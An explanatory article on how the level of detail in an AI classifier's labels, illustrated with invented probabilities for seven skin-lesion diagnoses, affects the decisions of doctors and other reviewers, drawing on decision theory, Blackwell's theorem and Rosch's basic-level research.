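# Choosing the level of detail in AI classifications that people must act on

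## Categories, hierarchies and the decisions that depend on them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case, such as a photograph, a medical scan or an email, to one of a set of categories. Most things belong to many categories because categories nest inside one another. In *Conceptual organization*, Medin and Waxman give the example of a furry creature that is a grey squirrel, a squirrel, a mammal, a vertebrate, an animal and a living thing. All of these names are true, but some are far more informative than others. Similarly, a program that detects a melanoma can correctly report it as "malignant", "melanoma" or a specific subtype of melanoma.

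The most useful name for a thing depends on what someone intends to do next. In *Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch makes this part of the definition, calling the sorting of things into classes "an inherently pragmatic function" because people act towards unique objects as members of a class. With an AI system, the person who acts is often a reviewer, someone who reads the system's output and decides or approves what follows, such as a dermatologist, a content moderator or a bank's fraud analyst. Reviewers seldom choose the categories they receive. Whoever assembled the training data usually chose them, sometimes years earlier and with another use in mind.

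### Categories, trees and probabilities

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a category as a number of objects that people consider equivalent. A taxonomy, or hierarchy, relates categories by inclusion. Each category except the topmost is entirely included in one broader category, which also contains other things. For example, all dogs are animals, but some animals are not dogs.

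Computer scientists draw a taxonomy as an upside-down tree. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (Cole, Wilber and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the root, at the top, covers everything, and each line downwards means that the lower category is a kind of the upper one. A category's parent is the one directly above it, and its children are those directly below. A leaf is a category with no children. Coarsening a label means replacing it with its parent, and this step can be repeated until the label is the root. Granularity, or level of detail, is how finely a set of categories divides its subject.

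A level is a layer of the tree. The term is most reliable when the layers are even, as in biological classification, where every species is the same number of steps below its kingdom. Cole and colleagues contrast this with OpenImages, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In its tree, "limousine" is below car, land vehicle and vehicle, while "bicycle wheel" is directly below the root, though neither is obviously more specific than the other. Counting steps in such a tree is therefore a poor measure of detail. Psychologists also single out one middle level, the basic level, at which people usually name things first. In an example from Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, that name is "chair" rather than "furniture" or "desk chair".

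The finest categories available are not always the best choice. According to Rosch and colleagues, fine categories let people predict more from a name, but telling things apart takes effort, which is wasted when the difference doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Finer classifications are also less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* states the general rule that "the more specific a claim, the less likely it is to be true."

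For a classifier the rule is simple arithmetic. The last stage of a typical image classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Usually the category with the highest probability becomes the label, as Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, explains. If those categories are the leaves of a tree, the probability of any broader category is the sum of the probabilities below it:

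P(u) = Σ P(v), where v runs over the children of u.

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, applied this formula to a tree of 2,032 skin diseases. The top level had three categories: benign lesions, malignant lesions and non-neoplastic lesions (those that are not tumours). Many diseases had too few images to learn from separately, so the network produced probabilities for 757 training classes, and its most specific answer was often broader than the most specific category in the tree. The researchers then added the probabilities of the classes within a broader category to get the probability of that category. In their illustration, seven benign classes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 give "benign" a probability of 0.6.

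Moving up the tree to a broader category never lowers the probability that the label is correct, but at the root, where that probability reaches 1, the label is useless.

The sums work only if each case belongs to exactly one leaf. Many real category lists don't meet that condition. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration's *MILK10k Benchmark* has eleven diagnostic categories and treats each score of 0.5 or more as a positive prediction, so one lesion can be positive for none, several or all of them. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Determinants of Surgical Decision-Making in Skin Cancer Screening* sorts patients' records into seven classes, but some patients had more than one finding, so the shares do not total 100% and adding two of them can count the same patient twice.

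### One lesion, seven diagnoses

The following chapters all use the same example, in which a classifier divides its probability among seven diagnoses for a pigmented spot on a patient's skin. The probabilities are invented, but the diagnoses come from HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 magnified skin images. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) released it for training and testing classifiers in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*.

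| Diagnosis | What it is | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Cancer of the melanocytes, the skin's pigment cells; early removal can cure it | 0.25 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Common skin cancer that rarely spreads to other organs but destroys the tissue around it | 0.20 |
| Actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma | Non-invasive growths that may progress to an invasive cancer | 0.15 |
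| Nevus (mole) | Benign growth of melanocytes | 0.30 |
| Benign keratinocytic lesion | Harmless growths of keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, such as "senile warts" | 0.05 |
| Dermatofibroma | Benign lump, possibly a reaction to a minor injury | 0.03 |
| Vascular lesion | Angiomas and other spots that get their colour from blood | 0.02 |

These seven leaves can be arranged in more than one tree. The first tree below groups them by malignancy and the second by the type of cell they grow from.

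```
BY MALIGNANCY

Lesion  1.00
├── Malignant  0.60
│   ├── Melanoma  0.25
│   ├── Basal cell carcinoma  0.20
│   └── Actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma  0.15
└── Benign  0.40
    ├── Nevus  0.30
    ├── Benign keratinocytic lesion  0.05
    ├── Dermatofibroma  0.03
    └── Vascular lesion  0.02


BY CELL OF ORIGIN

Lesion  1.00
├── Melanocytic  0.55
│   ├── Nevus  0.30
│   └── Melanoma  0.25
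├── Keratinocytic  0.40
│   ├── Basal cell carcinoma  0.20
│   ├── Actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma  0.15
│   └── Benign keratinocytic lesion  0.05
└── Other  0.05
    ├── Dermatofibroma  0.03
    └── Vascular lesion  0.02
```

Researchers have built hierarchies of skin disease that start from malignancy and others that start from cell type. *Neural Networks-Based On-Site Dermatologic Diagnosis through Hyperspectral Epidermal Images* first divides tumours into benign and malignant, then divides each group into melanocytic and epidermal. *Prediction of skin disease using a new cytological taxonomy* (Bu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) arranges 1,000 diseases under keratinocytes, melanocytes or neither. An expert panel convened through ISIC used both principles. *International Skin Imaging Collaboration-Designated Diagnoses (ISIC-DX)* (Scope, Liopyris and colleagues, 2025) maps 362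 diagnostic terms to three broad categories (benign, malignant and indeterminate) and to 41 categories of cell or tissue.

The most probable single diagnosis is a nevus, which is harmless, yet the lesion is more likely malignant than benign. This is because most of the benign probability is in one leaf, while the malignant probability is divided among three. A reviewer who saw only the most probable diagnosis and one who saw only the most probable branch of the first tree would therefore form opposite impressions of the same patient. Whether the patient should have a biopsy depends on the consequences of each mistake as well as on the probabilities.

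Skin conditions need not be divided into seven classes. Tschandl and colleagues chose their classes for simplicity and for use as a benchmark, and they put three kinds of benign keratosis into one class even though the three can look different under magnification. *MILK10k* (2025), a newer collection, covers 48 diagnoses. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) re-sorts an image collection from 23 broad categories into 498 fine ones. It splits the old category for psoriasis, lichen planus and related diseases into 27, of which 17 are types of psoriasis.

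### Three kinds of mismatch

To judge whether a set of categories suits a decision, it helps to compare it with the decision partition, which groups possible cases by the best action for each. A granularity mismatch exists when the reported categories group cases differently from the decision partition, and this can happen in three ways.

A category is *too coarse* when it contains cases that call for different actions. Suppose a hire car's papers list its engine only as "combustion". The driver then knows to go to a filling station rather than a charging point, but not whether to use petrol or diesel, and a wrong guess is expensive. "Malignant" is also too coarse for a doctor planning treatment. Tschandl and colleagues note that melanoma and basal cell carcinoma may need different treatment on a different timescale, and that doctors can treat actinic keratoses locally, without surgery. They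 therefore say clinicians have to make specific diagnoses as well as separate malignant from benign.

Categories are *too fine* when several of them lead to the same action. Suppose a weather forecast gives drizzle, steady rain and showers a probability of 0.2 each and dry weather 0.4. Dry weather is the most probable category, but the chance of getting wet is 0.6. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can add up the three wet categories if the forecast shows all four probabilities, but will leave the umbrella at home if it shows only the most probable category. In medicine, the user must also know which fine categories belong together, and a family doctor may not recognise all 17 types of psoriasis. *SkinFlow* (2026) allows for this in its tests of a diagnostic model, where related diagnoses at different levels can count, on the grounds that effective clinical decisions do not always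 require the exact subtype.

In the remaining kind, the categories *cut across* the distinction that matters. Suppose a household sorts its laundry into shirts, socks and trousers, but whites have to be washed separately from colours. Every pile contains both. Merging the piles doesn't separate them, and splitting the piles helps only if the split follows colour. Rosch and colleagues had the same problem when choosing categories for their experiments, and dropped "food" because it cuts across so many other taxonomies.

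The two skin trees cut across each other in this way. "Melanocytic" covers both melanoma and the ordinary mole, and "benign" covers lesions from all three cell groups. A reviewer who receives only the three upper probabilities of the second tree (0.55, 0.40 and 0.05) therefore can't work out the chance of cancer. The last group contains only benign leaves, but the probability in each of the other two could belong entirely to benign leaves or entirely to malignant ones, so the chance of cancer could be anything from 0 to 0.95. Adding up the probabilities of the malignant leaves gives 0.60.

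A short test distinguishes the three. If merging groups in the decision partition produces the reported categories, the report is too coarse. If merging reported categories produces the decision partition, the report is too fine. If neither works, the two partitions cut across each other. The test must be applied to a particular decision. For example, "combustion engine" is too coarse for choosing fuel but adequate for enforcing a city-centre ban on such cars.

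### Four other faults

A label can fail its reader for reasons that have nothing to do with granularity, and the remedies differ.

The plainest failure is a *wrong label*, such as "nevus" for a lesion that is a melanoma. Esteva and colleagues found that their network and the two dermatologists they compared it with all confused benign and malignant melanocytic lesions noticeably often. A mismatched label may be entirely true, so better accuracy on the same categories would not help the driver at the pump.

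A probability can also be *badly calibrated*. A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the lesions to which it gives a 0.30 chance of being a nevus, about 30% turn out to be nevi. If only 10% do, the probability is misleading, even if the category is the one the reviewer needs. Summing the leaf probabilities does not fix this, because errors in the leaves generally carry over into their parents.

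A *vague category* is one with borderline cases. Égré reports that people disagree about whether a lift counts as a vehicle, and that the same person may answer differently on different occasions. A category can be broad without being vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "prime number", which covers a great many things but has no borderline cases. In the skin example, the borderline case is actinic keratosis, which some authors regard as a precursor of cancer and not as a cancer. The first tree counts that whole leaf as malignant. Moving it to the benign side lowers the probability of malignancy from 0.60 to 0.45, although nothing about the patient or the classifier has changed. Experts seem to have the most difficulty with categories meant for doubtful cases. In the first round of the ISIC survey, they did not reach agreement on 6 of the 13 terms under "indeterminate",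 compared with about one in twenty of the benign and malignant terms.

Sometimes a classification seems vague only because information is missing. Tschandl and colleagues excluded pathology reports such as "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ". More evidence might settle a case like that. A laboratory test seems less likely to settle whether a precursor should be called a carcinoma.

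Finally, the right category may be *missing*. The seven HAM10000 classes covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen at the two clinics that supplied the images, so fewer than 5% fit none of them. The seven probabilities still add up to 1 for those lesions, so one of the seven classes will still rank highest. *SphOR* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that knows five types of skin cancer and labels a sixth type as one of the five. Methods for open-set recognition try to prevent this by letting a classifier answer "unknown". *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes that unknown cases in medicine tend to be ambiguous or rare presentations, unlike the clearly distinct types of object that researchers hold back in ordinary image tests. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a category is missing or an existing one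 is vague.

A case that resembles nothing in the training data may get a low probability for every category, but reviewers cannot count on that warning. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that current wildlife classifiers stay overconfident when they meet classes outside their training. Reviewers can therefore see an ordinary label with a misleadingly high probability when the correct category is missing.

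## When a label carries enough information for a decision

Working out a decision partition takes a list of the cases that might be true, the actions open to the user and the cost of each action in each case. Van Rooij (2009), in *Comparing Questions and Answers*, defines the group for an action as the set of cases in which that action is better than every alternative. In terms of costs:

D(a) = {s : L(a, s) < L(b, s) for every other action b}

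Here L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a when the true case is s. The definition assumes that each case has exactly one best action. If two actions tie for best, the case can go in either group.

In the running example, the decision is whether to biopsy the lesion. We assign a loss of 20 to missing a cancer, 1 to a needless biopsy and 0 to the right choice. These figures, like the probabilities, are invented. The right choice can be set to zero because a decision between two actions depends only on how much worse the wrong choice is in each case. Statisticians often call this extra loss regret, as Marschak (1969) notes in *Economics of Information Systems*. The decision partition has two groups, the three malignant diagnoses and the four benign ones.

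If the user knows that a label is true, the label is enough when one action is best for every case it covers. For deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion, "malignant" is enough, and "melanoma" gives more detail than the user needs. "Melanocytic" is not enough because it covers both melanoma, which needs a biopsy, and ordinary moles, which don't.

Van Rooij also measures the value of an answer as the expected result of the best action after hearing it, minus the expected result of the action the user would otherwise have taken. That value is zero unless the answer changes the action. For example, a doctor who already knows that the lesion is malignant gains nothing from the label "melanoma" when deciding whether to biopsy it.

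### When the diagnosis is uncertain

When a classifier leaves some doubt about the diagnosis, as it usually does, a report suffices if it leads to the same action as the full probabilities would. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a rational user needs only the full probabilities to find the best action, provided that they are well calibrated and the user has no relevant information that the model lacks. This makes the full probabilities the natural standard for judging a report.

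Let p be the probability that the lesion is malignant. The expected costs are:

- with a biopsy: (1 − p) × 1
- without a biopsy: p × 20

The expected losses from doing a biopsy and from leaving the lesion alone are equal at p = 1/21, or about 0.048, so a biopsy is right above that. In the example p is 0.60, which gives an expected loss of 0.40 for a biopsy and 12 for leaving the lesion alone. Yet the most probable leaf is "nevus", and a reviewer who acted on that label would leave the lesion alone, with thirty times the expected loss of a biopsy. Counting actinic keratosis as benign lowers p to 0.45, but a biopsy is still right because its expected loss is 0.55, compared with 9 for leaving the lesion alone.

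Hullman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a doctor assessing a photograph thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma but may still do better to follow up as if the patient had melanoma.

Even a reviewer who knows what share of lesions labelled "nevus" turn out to be cancers, and biopsies all of them if the share exceeds 1/21, will treat some lesions wrongly. A second lesion with a 0.99 probability of being a nevus and 0.01 of being a melanoma would get the same label, but its expected loss would be 0.99 with a biopsy and only 0.20 if left alone. No rule based on the label alone handles both lesions correctly. In general, a report is insufficient if it can accompany two sets of probabilities that call for different actions.

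Choosing the right level of the tree doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose a system reports only the more probable of "malignant" and "benign", and a third lesion has p = 0.10. The system labels it "benign", but the expected loss is 0.90 with a biopsy and 2 without one. With these losses, acting on the label leads to the wrong choice for every lesion with p between 1/21 and 1/2, even though the two categories match the decision partition exactly.

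One remedy is to move the cut-off to 1/21 and report "biopsy" or "no biopsy". That label is enough only for users who consider a missed cancer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A clinic that considers it 5 times as bad would need a cut-off of 1/6. Categories defined by the action they call for generally have this weakness. Reporting p instead lets each clinic apply its own cut-off.

### When cases in one group have different stakes

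The single number p is enough in the example because every missed cancer is assigned the same harm. If a missed melanoma instead had a harm of 100 and a missed basal cell carcinoma a harm of 5, the decision partition would stay the same, since both would still need a biopsy, but p would no longer be enough. For a lesion with p = 0.05, leaving it alone has an expected harm of 5 if all of that probability belongs to melanoma, and 0.25 if it all belongs to basal cell carcinoma. A biopsy has an expected harm of 0.95 in both cases, so it is the right choice only in the first.

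In an example from Van Rooij, John is deciding whether to go to a party where he might meet Mary, who has an even chance of coming. If she comes, going is worth 12 to him if she would welcome his advances and 2 if she wouldn't, which are equally likely. If she doesn't come, staying at home is worth 8. The wrong choice is worth nothing in either case. Staying has an expected value of 4 and going 3.5, so he stays. If he learns that she would welcome him, the expected value of going rises to 6, so he goes. The news changes his decision without changing the probability of either group in his decision partition, which are that Mary comes and that she doesn't.

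Under uncertainty, the safe rule is therefore stricter, and two cases can be merged only if every action has the same payoff in both. The economist Jacob Marschak's *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (1963) names the idea in its title, and his 1969 paper merges events on this principle. The documentation of Linglib, a software library for formal linguistics, calls the result the "sufficient partition" (*Partition-Decision Adjunction*), the coarsest partition that keeps every distinction relevant to the user's payoffs. It is at least as fine as the decision partition. The two are identical in the original biopsy example, but if each cancer has its own payoffs, the user needs a separate probability for each one.

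### From biopsy to treatment

Suppose a laboratory confirms that the lesion is malignant but doesn't give the type, and the doctor has to choose a treatment. Tschandl and colleagues pointed out that the three malignant diagnoses can require different treatments. The costs below are invented.

| Treatment | If melanoma | If basal cell carcinoma | If actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma |
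|---|---|---|---|
| Wide surgery | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Narrow surgery | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Local treatment without surgery | 20 | 6 | 0 |

Each column has its zero in a different row, so the decision partition separates all three diagnoses. The label "malignant" was sufficient for the biopsy decision but is too coarse for this one.

The doctor can still compare the treatments by their expected losses. Dividing the three original probabilities by their sum, 0.60, gives about 0.42 for melanoma, 0.33 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.25 for the keratosis group. The expected losses are then 2.25 for wide surgery, 6.75 for narrow surgery and 10.33 for local treatment. Wide surgery is the best choice, but more than half of such patients would have a larger operation than they need.

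An exact diagnosis would reduce the expected cost to zero, so it is worth 2.25 here, although it was worth nothing for the biopsy decision. The doctor should therefore pay at most 2.25 for a test that provides it.

### One report for two users

Many systems have more than one user. Suppose the doctor deciding on a biopsy shares the classifier with a laboratory that prepares different materials for melanocytic, keratinocytic and other lesions. The doctor needs the two groups of the malignancy tree, and the laboratory needs the three groups of the cell-of-origin tree.

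A category that serves both users must fit inside one of the doctor's groups and one of the laboratory's. The largest such categories are the overlaps between the two sets of groups. Combining two groups with three could produce six overlaps, but there are five because none of the "other" lesions is malignant.

| Diagnoses in the category | Doctor | Laboratory | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Biopsy | Melanocytic | 0.25 |
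| Nevus | No biopsy | Melanocytic | 0.30 |
| Basal cell carcinoma; actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma | Biopsy | Keratinocytic | 0.35 |
| Benign keratinocytic lesion | No biopsy | Keratinocytic | 0.05 |
| Dermatofibroma; vascular lesion | No biopsy | Other | 0.05 |

This is the coarsest partition that serves both the doctor and the laboratory, because merging any two rows would mix cases that at least one of them has to treat differently. The category in the third row doesn't exist in either tree, so a developer limited to the nodes of one tree would have to report those two diagnoses separately.

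A third user who had to choose the treatment would need that row split, leaving six categories for seven diagnoses. Adding a user may require splitting categories but never allows merging them. A developer with many users, or unknown ones, will therefore end up with categories close to the most specific labels available.

### The case for reporting everything

That pressure leads to a general argument for always reporting the finest detail available:

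1. Anyone who has the probabilities of the leaves can add them up to get the probability of any broader category.
2. Whatever distinction a report leaves out, some possible decision depends on it.
3. Developers can't foresee every decision their users will face.
4. Users can ignore detail they don't need, so extra detail never makes a decision worse.

Therefore a system should report the probability of every leaf.

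A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s supports this argument. He called any source of information an "experiment" and described it by how probable each of its reports is in each possible case. Suppose someone alters source A's reports before passing them on, using a rule that may be random but doesn't depend on the true case. Marschak calls this garbling. By Blackwell's theorem, source B is a garbled version of A if and only if A is at least as good as B for every user and every decision.

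One direction is easy, since a user of A could do the garbling and then act as a user of B would. The converse is harder, and Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for two possible cases and left the general question open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof of the equivalence and removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

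QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a small numerical example that can be read as a skin test with three possible reports.

| True state | "Suspicious" | "Unclear" | "Reassuring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Benign | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If a coin toss changes each "unclear" report to either "suspicious" or "reassuring", a malignant lesion is reported as "suspicious" with probability 0.75 and "reassuring" with probability 0.25. For a benign lesion, these probabilities are reversed. Someone who sees only the altered reports can't tell which ones were originally "unclear".

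Suppose that one lesion in ten is malignant and the biopsy costs are the original ones. With the three-way test, the best policy is to biopsy every lesion that isn't labelled "reassuring". Needless biopsies then cost 0.36 per lesion and missed cancers 0.20, for a total of 0.56. With the two-way test, needless biopsies cost 0.225 and missed cancers 0.50, for a total of 0.725. With no test, the best policy is to biopsy every lesion, at a cost of 0.90. For some other decisions the two tests would do equally well, but the two-way test can never do better.

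Replacing several fine labels with one broad label is a form of garbling that involves no randomness. Marschak shows that when reports contain no errors, one source is at least as informative as another if and only if its categories are at least as fine. He concludes that adding detail at no cost "cannot do damage, since the detail can be ignored."

If neither of two partitions is finer than the other, each is more valuable than the other for some decision, according to a result that van Rooij credits to Marschak and Radner. For example, at the upper levels of the two skin trees, the malignancy tree is better for the doctor and the cell-of-origin tree is better for the laboratory, so neither is more informative in general.

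The leaf probabilities are also useful to users who know something the classifier doesn't. Suppose the doctor has a test result that rules out melanoma but has no bearing on the other diagnoses. With all seven probabilities, the doctor can remove melanoma's 0.25 and rescale the rest, which gives a malignancy probability of 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. The doctor couldn't work this out from "malignant: 0.60" alone, because the whole 0.60 might have belonged to melanoma, in which case the test would have ruled out malignancy.

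### Noisy numbers and missing numbers

Blackwell's theorem applies to users who know how often each report occurs in each case. In practice, users have to estimate these frequencies, which is harder to do accurately for fine categories. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that the number of examples needed for calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes.

Errors in the leaves can then accumulate in the sums. If a lesion's true probability of malignancy is 0.01 and a classifier overstates each of the three malignant leaves by 0.02, the sum is 0.07. That is above 1/21, so the doctor orders a biopsy that isn't worth doing. A classifier trained only to separate malignant from benign, and overstating malignancy by 0.02, would give 0.03, and the doctor would rightly leave the lesion alone. Errors can also cancel. If a classifier gives basal cell carcinoma some of the probability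 that belongs to melanoma, the probability of malignancy is still correct, although the choice of treatment may suffer. So unreliable leaves don't always make the broader categories unreliable, and a developer should check calibration at the level where the user will act.

Users can partly protect themselves if they know how large the errors are. Expected calibration error, a common measure, averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. According to Hullman and colleagues, it sets an upper limit on the loss from trusting the predictions in any decision with bounded payoffs. The actual loss may be much smaller than this limit.

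The argument also fails when the user sees only the top label, because calculating the sums requires all the leaf probabilities. The user can't work out the top branch from the top leaf. The lesion in the running example, for instance, has the same top leaf as the one with a 0.99 probability of being a nevus, but a different top branch. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to prefer the top leaf. In the running example, only the coarser label leads to the right decision.

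One intermediate design between a single label and seven probabilities is a short list of possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction methods build lists that contain the truth with a chosen probability. Hullman and colleagues object that such a list doesn't show which entries are more credible. How much this matters depends on the entries. "Melanoma or basal cell carcinoma" is enough to decide on a biopsy, while "melanoma or nevus" leaves the decision open. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) factors in the consequences of the user's decisions, so that the entries in a list tend to call for similar actions. In its dermatology case study, the lists follow the hierarchy of skin diseases.

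### Readers who can't ignore the detail

Users can ignore spare detail only if they know which detail to ignore. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a doctor who doesn't. Three tests help to predict a patient's risk. Their correct weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. An algorithm decides which results the doctor sees. In this model, a hidden test adds the square of its correct weight to the doctor's average squared error, and a visible test adds the square of the doctor's mistake about its weight.

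| Tests the doctor sees | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.2525 |
| Second and third only | 0.0925 |

A doctor who sees every test result can make worse decisions than one who sees none, because the doctor gives the most informative test far too much weight. A family doctor who receives probabilities for 17 types of psoriasis could similarly give a rare subtype with an alarming name more weight than it deserves.

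But hiding the test also has a drawback, because the doctor never learns to use it. If the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, showing all three tests leads to a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Showing only the best two leads to a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. By the third patient, showing all three has the lower total loss. The best level of detail for someone who uses a system once may therefore be wrong for someone who uses it every day.

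Limited attention causes a different problem, which can affect even a reader who interprets everything correctly. Economists study it with models of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of looking more closely against the effort. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) apply such a model to people who receive advice from an AI system and then decide how much more to check. They judge the advice by the quality of the final decision and don't count the effort spent checking.

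In one example, a patient is severely ill with probability 0.1, at low risk with probability 0.3, and otherwise has a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Treatment is worth 3, 1 and −3 respectively, and no treatment is worth 0. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate, and the decisions are worth 0.364 on average. If an AI system identifies severe cases perfectly but doesn't separate the other two groups, the doctor treats the severe cases and leaves the rest untreated without investigating them. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, even though the advice is never wrong.

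"Not severe" is too coarse for this decision because it covers both patients whom the treatment would help and patients whom it would harm. The doctor's own checks used to supply some of the missing detail, but the advice made them seem not worth the effort. Perfect labels for all three groups would have raised the value to 0.60, so the example is more an argument against adding only some detail than against using the finest detail. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever advice can do this kind of harm, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

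This is consistent with Blackwell's result. In the treatment example, the doctor's net value after effort is 0.300 instead of 0.120, but the patients are worse off. Chen and colleagues also show that, for a broad class of attention costs, this harm can't occur when there are only two possible cases, such as malignant and benign, whatever the actions and payoffs.

Low-stakes categories can also draw attention away from important ones. In another of their examples, a reader sorts cases into three classes where a correct answer is worth 30 and a routine class where it is worth 5. Without advice, the reader concentrates on telling the three important classes apart. Advice that makes the routine class look more likely shifts some of the reader's attention to it, and the average value of the decisions falls by only about 0.6%, from 4.594 to 4.567. Both examples are theoretical, so they show that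 such harm is possible but not how common it is.

### Deciding what to leave out

A well-meaning adviser may have reason to withhold detail if it can do harm. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) studies how such an adviser should withhold information from an inattentive reader. Advisers with interests of their own may also prefer to be vague. According to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), Rayo and Segal showed in 2010 that a sender who commits in advance to a disclosure rule will generally do best by pooling different cases into coarse groups. A buyer therefore can't tell from a product's broad categories alone whose interests they serve.

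A system can, however, store all seven probabilities and show the doctor only the chance of malignancy, with the rest available on request. Detail that is stored but not shown takes none of the reader's attention, so the argument for the finest detail is much stronger for what a system records than for what it displays.

The remaining choice is when to show more than the label. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate for each case how much an extra piece of information would reduce the expected loss from human error. If the system can show the information only so often, the best policy is to show it where the expected reduction is largest, and never where it would increase the expected loss. To estimate these reductions, the researchers need decisions on the same cases from people who saw the information and from others who didn't.

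On benchmark datasets, their method led to better decisions than always or never showing the information. In two user studies, it did at least as well as letting participants choose when to see the information. However, the advantage varied between tasks, possibly because people follow advice less when they haven't asked for it.

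## The level at which people and models name things

People usually call a thing by its basic-level name, such as "chair", whether or not that name suits their purpose. They rarely work out a decision partition first. Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued that people favour this level in perception, action and speech. Vision-language models, which take in a picture and reply in words, learn from text that people wrote, so they may also favour basic-level names. If so, their labels will tend to suit ordinary conversation, but a reviewer's decision may need a different level of detail.

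### Shared attributes and movements

Rosch and colleagues tested the idea on nine taxonomies of everyday nouns: furniture, tools, clothing, vehicles, fruit, musical instruments, trees, fish and birds. Each had one broad name, three middle names and six narrow ones (for example "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair"), for 90 names in all. In the first experiment, 200 students had 90 seconds per name to list every attribute they could think of. Each student saw nine names from a single level, so 20 students described each name. The researchers counted an attribute as shared if at least six of the 20 listed it.

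In the second experiment, 200 volunteers described the body movements they make when using each object. A movement counted if at least four people described the same body part doing the same thing at the same point in the sequence.

| Taxonomy | Attributes: broad | Middle | Narrow | Movements: broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
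| Tools | 3 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Vehicles | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

Both counts rise sharply from the broad names to the middle ones and then change little. The pattern is clearest for movements. The only movement people shared for "furniture" was scanning it with their eyes. For "chair" they described turning round, bending their knees and lowering their weight onto the seat, and they described much the same movements for kitchen chairs and living-room chairs. Seven judges also went through the attribute lists and removed whatever they all thought untrue of the whole category, which left "furniture" with no attributes.

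Shapes gave a similar result. The researchers drew the average of two outlines and asked students what it was. Students correctly named 78% of the averages made from two objects with the same basic name, such as two chairs. When the outlines came from two different kinds of furniture, clothing, vehicle or animal, students did no better than chance at choosing even the broad category, unless they could still recognize one of the original objects.

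For living things, the basic level was more general than Rosch and colleagues had expected. They had predicted that "maple", "trout" and "sparrow" would be basic, because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that plant names at this level were the first to develop in a language. But the students listed 11 shared attributes for "bird" and an average of only 14.7 for "cardinal", "eagle" and "sparrow". The results for "tree" and "fish" were similar. The researchers suggested that their city-dwelling students didn't know what distinguishes one kind of tree or fish from another. If they were right, the basic level depends partly on how much people know about the things they are naming.

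One explanation for the jump at the middle level is that objects with the same basic name have the same parts. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, reexamined the attribute lists for the six non-living taxonomies and found that parts made up 20% of the attributes at the broad level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the narrow level. Parts connect an object's appearance with its use. A handle, for example, has a recognisable shape and is also the place to grip. However, Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, still found a basic level when he taught people invented categories of coloured rectangles that had no parts in common. He proposed instead that basic categories are both informative and distinctive. "Vehicle" is distinctive but not very informative, while "two-door sedan" is informative but hard to tell from "four-door sedan".

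### Naming and recognising

Rosch and colleagues tested which names people choose by asking students to write the name of each object in a packet of colour pictures. The packets differed in how specific a name had to be to tell the pictures apart. In one version, "furniture" would have been enough because the packet held only one piece of furniture. Another version held both a kitchen chair and a living-room chair, so only names as specific as "kitchen chair" would distinguish them.

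The packets made almost no difference. Of the 1,618 names recorded, 1,595 were at the basic level, 14 were narrower and one was broader. Even when only narrow names would have distinguished the pictures, students used basic names 530 times out of 540. A follow-up test showed that they knew the broad names and nearly all the narrow names for the non-living objects. But nobody had to pick out a picture from what they wrote, so the experiment shows which names people use by default, not which they would use for a listener who needed more detail.

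Recognition followed the same order in another experiment, in which 45 students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. For matching pairs, students took an average of 535 milliseconds with basic names, 591 with broad names and 659 with narrow ones. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise an object at the basic level, then infer the broader category or look more closely to identify the narrower one.

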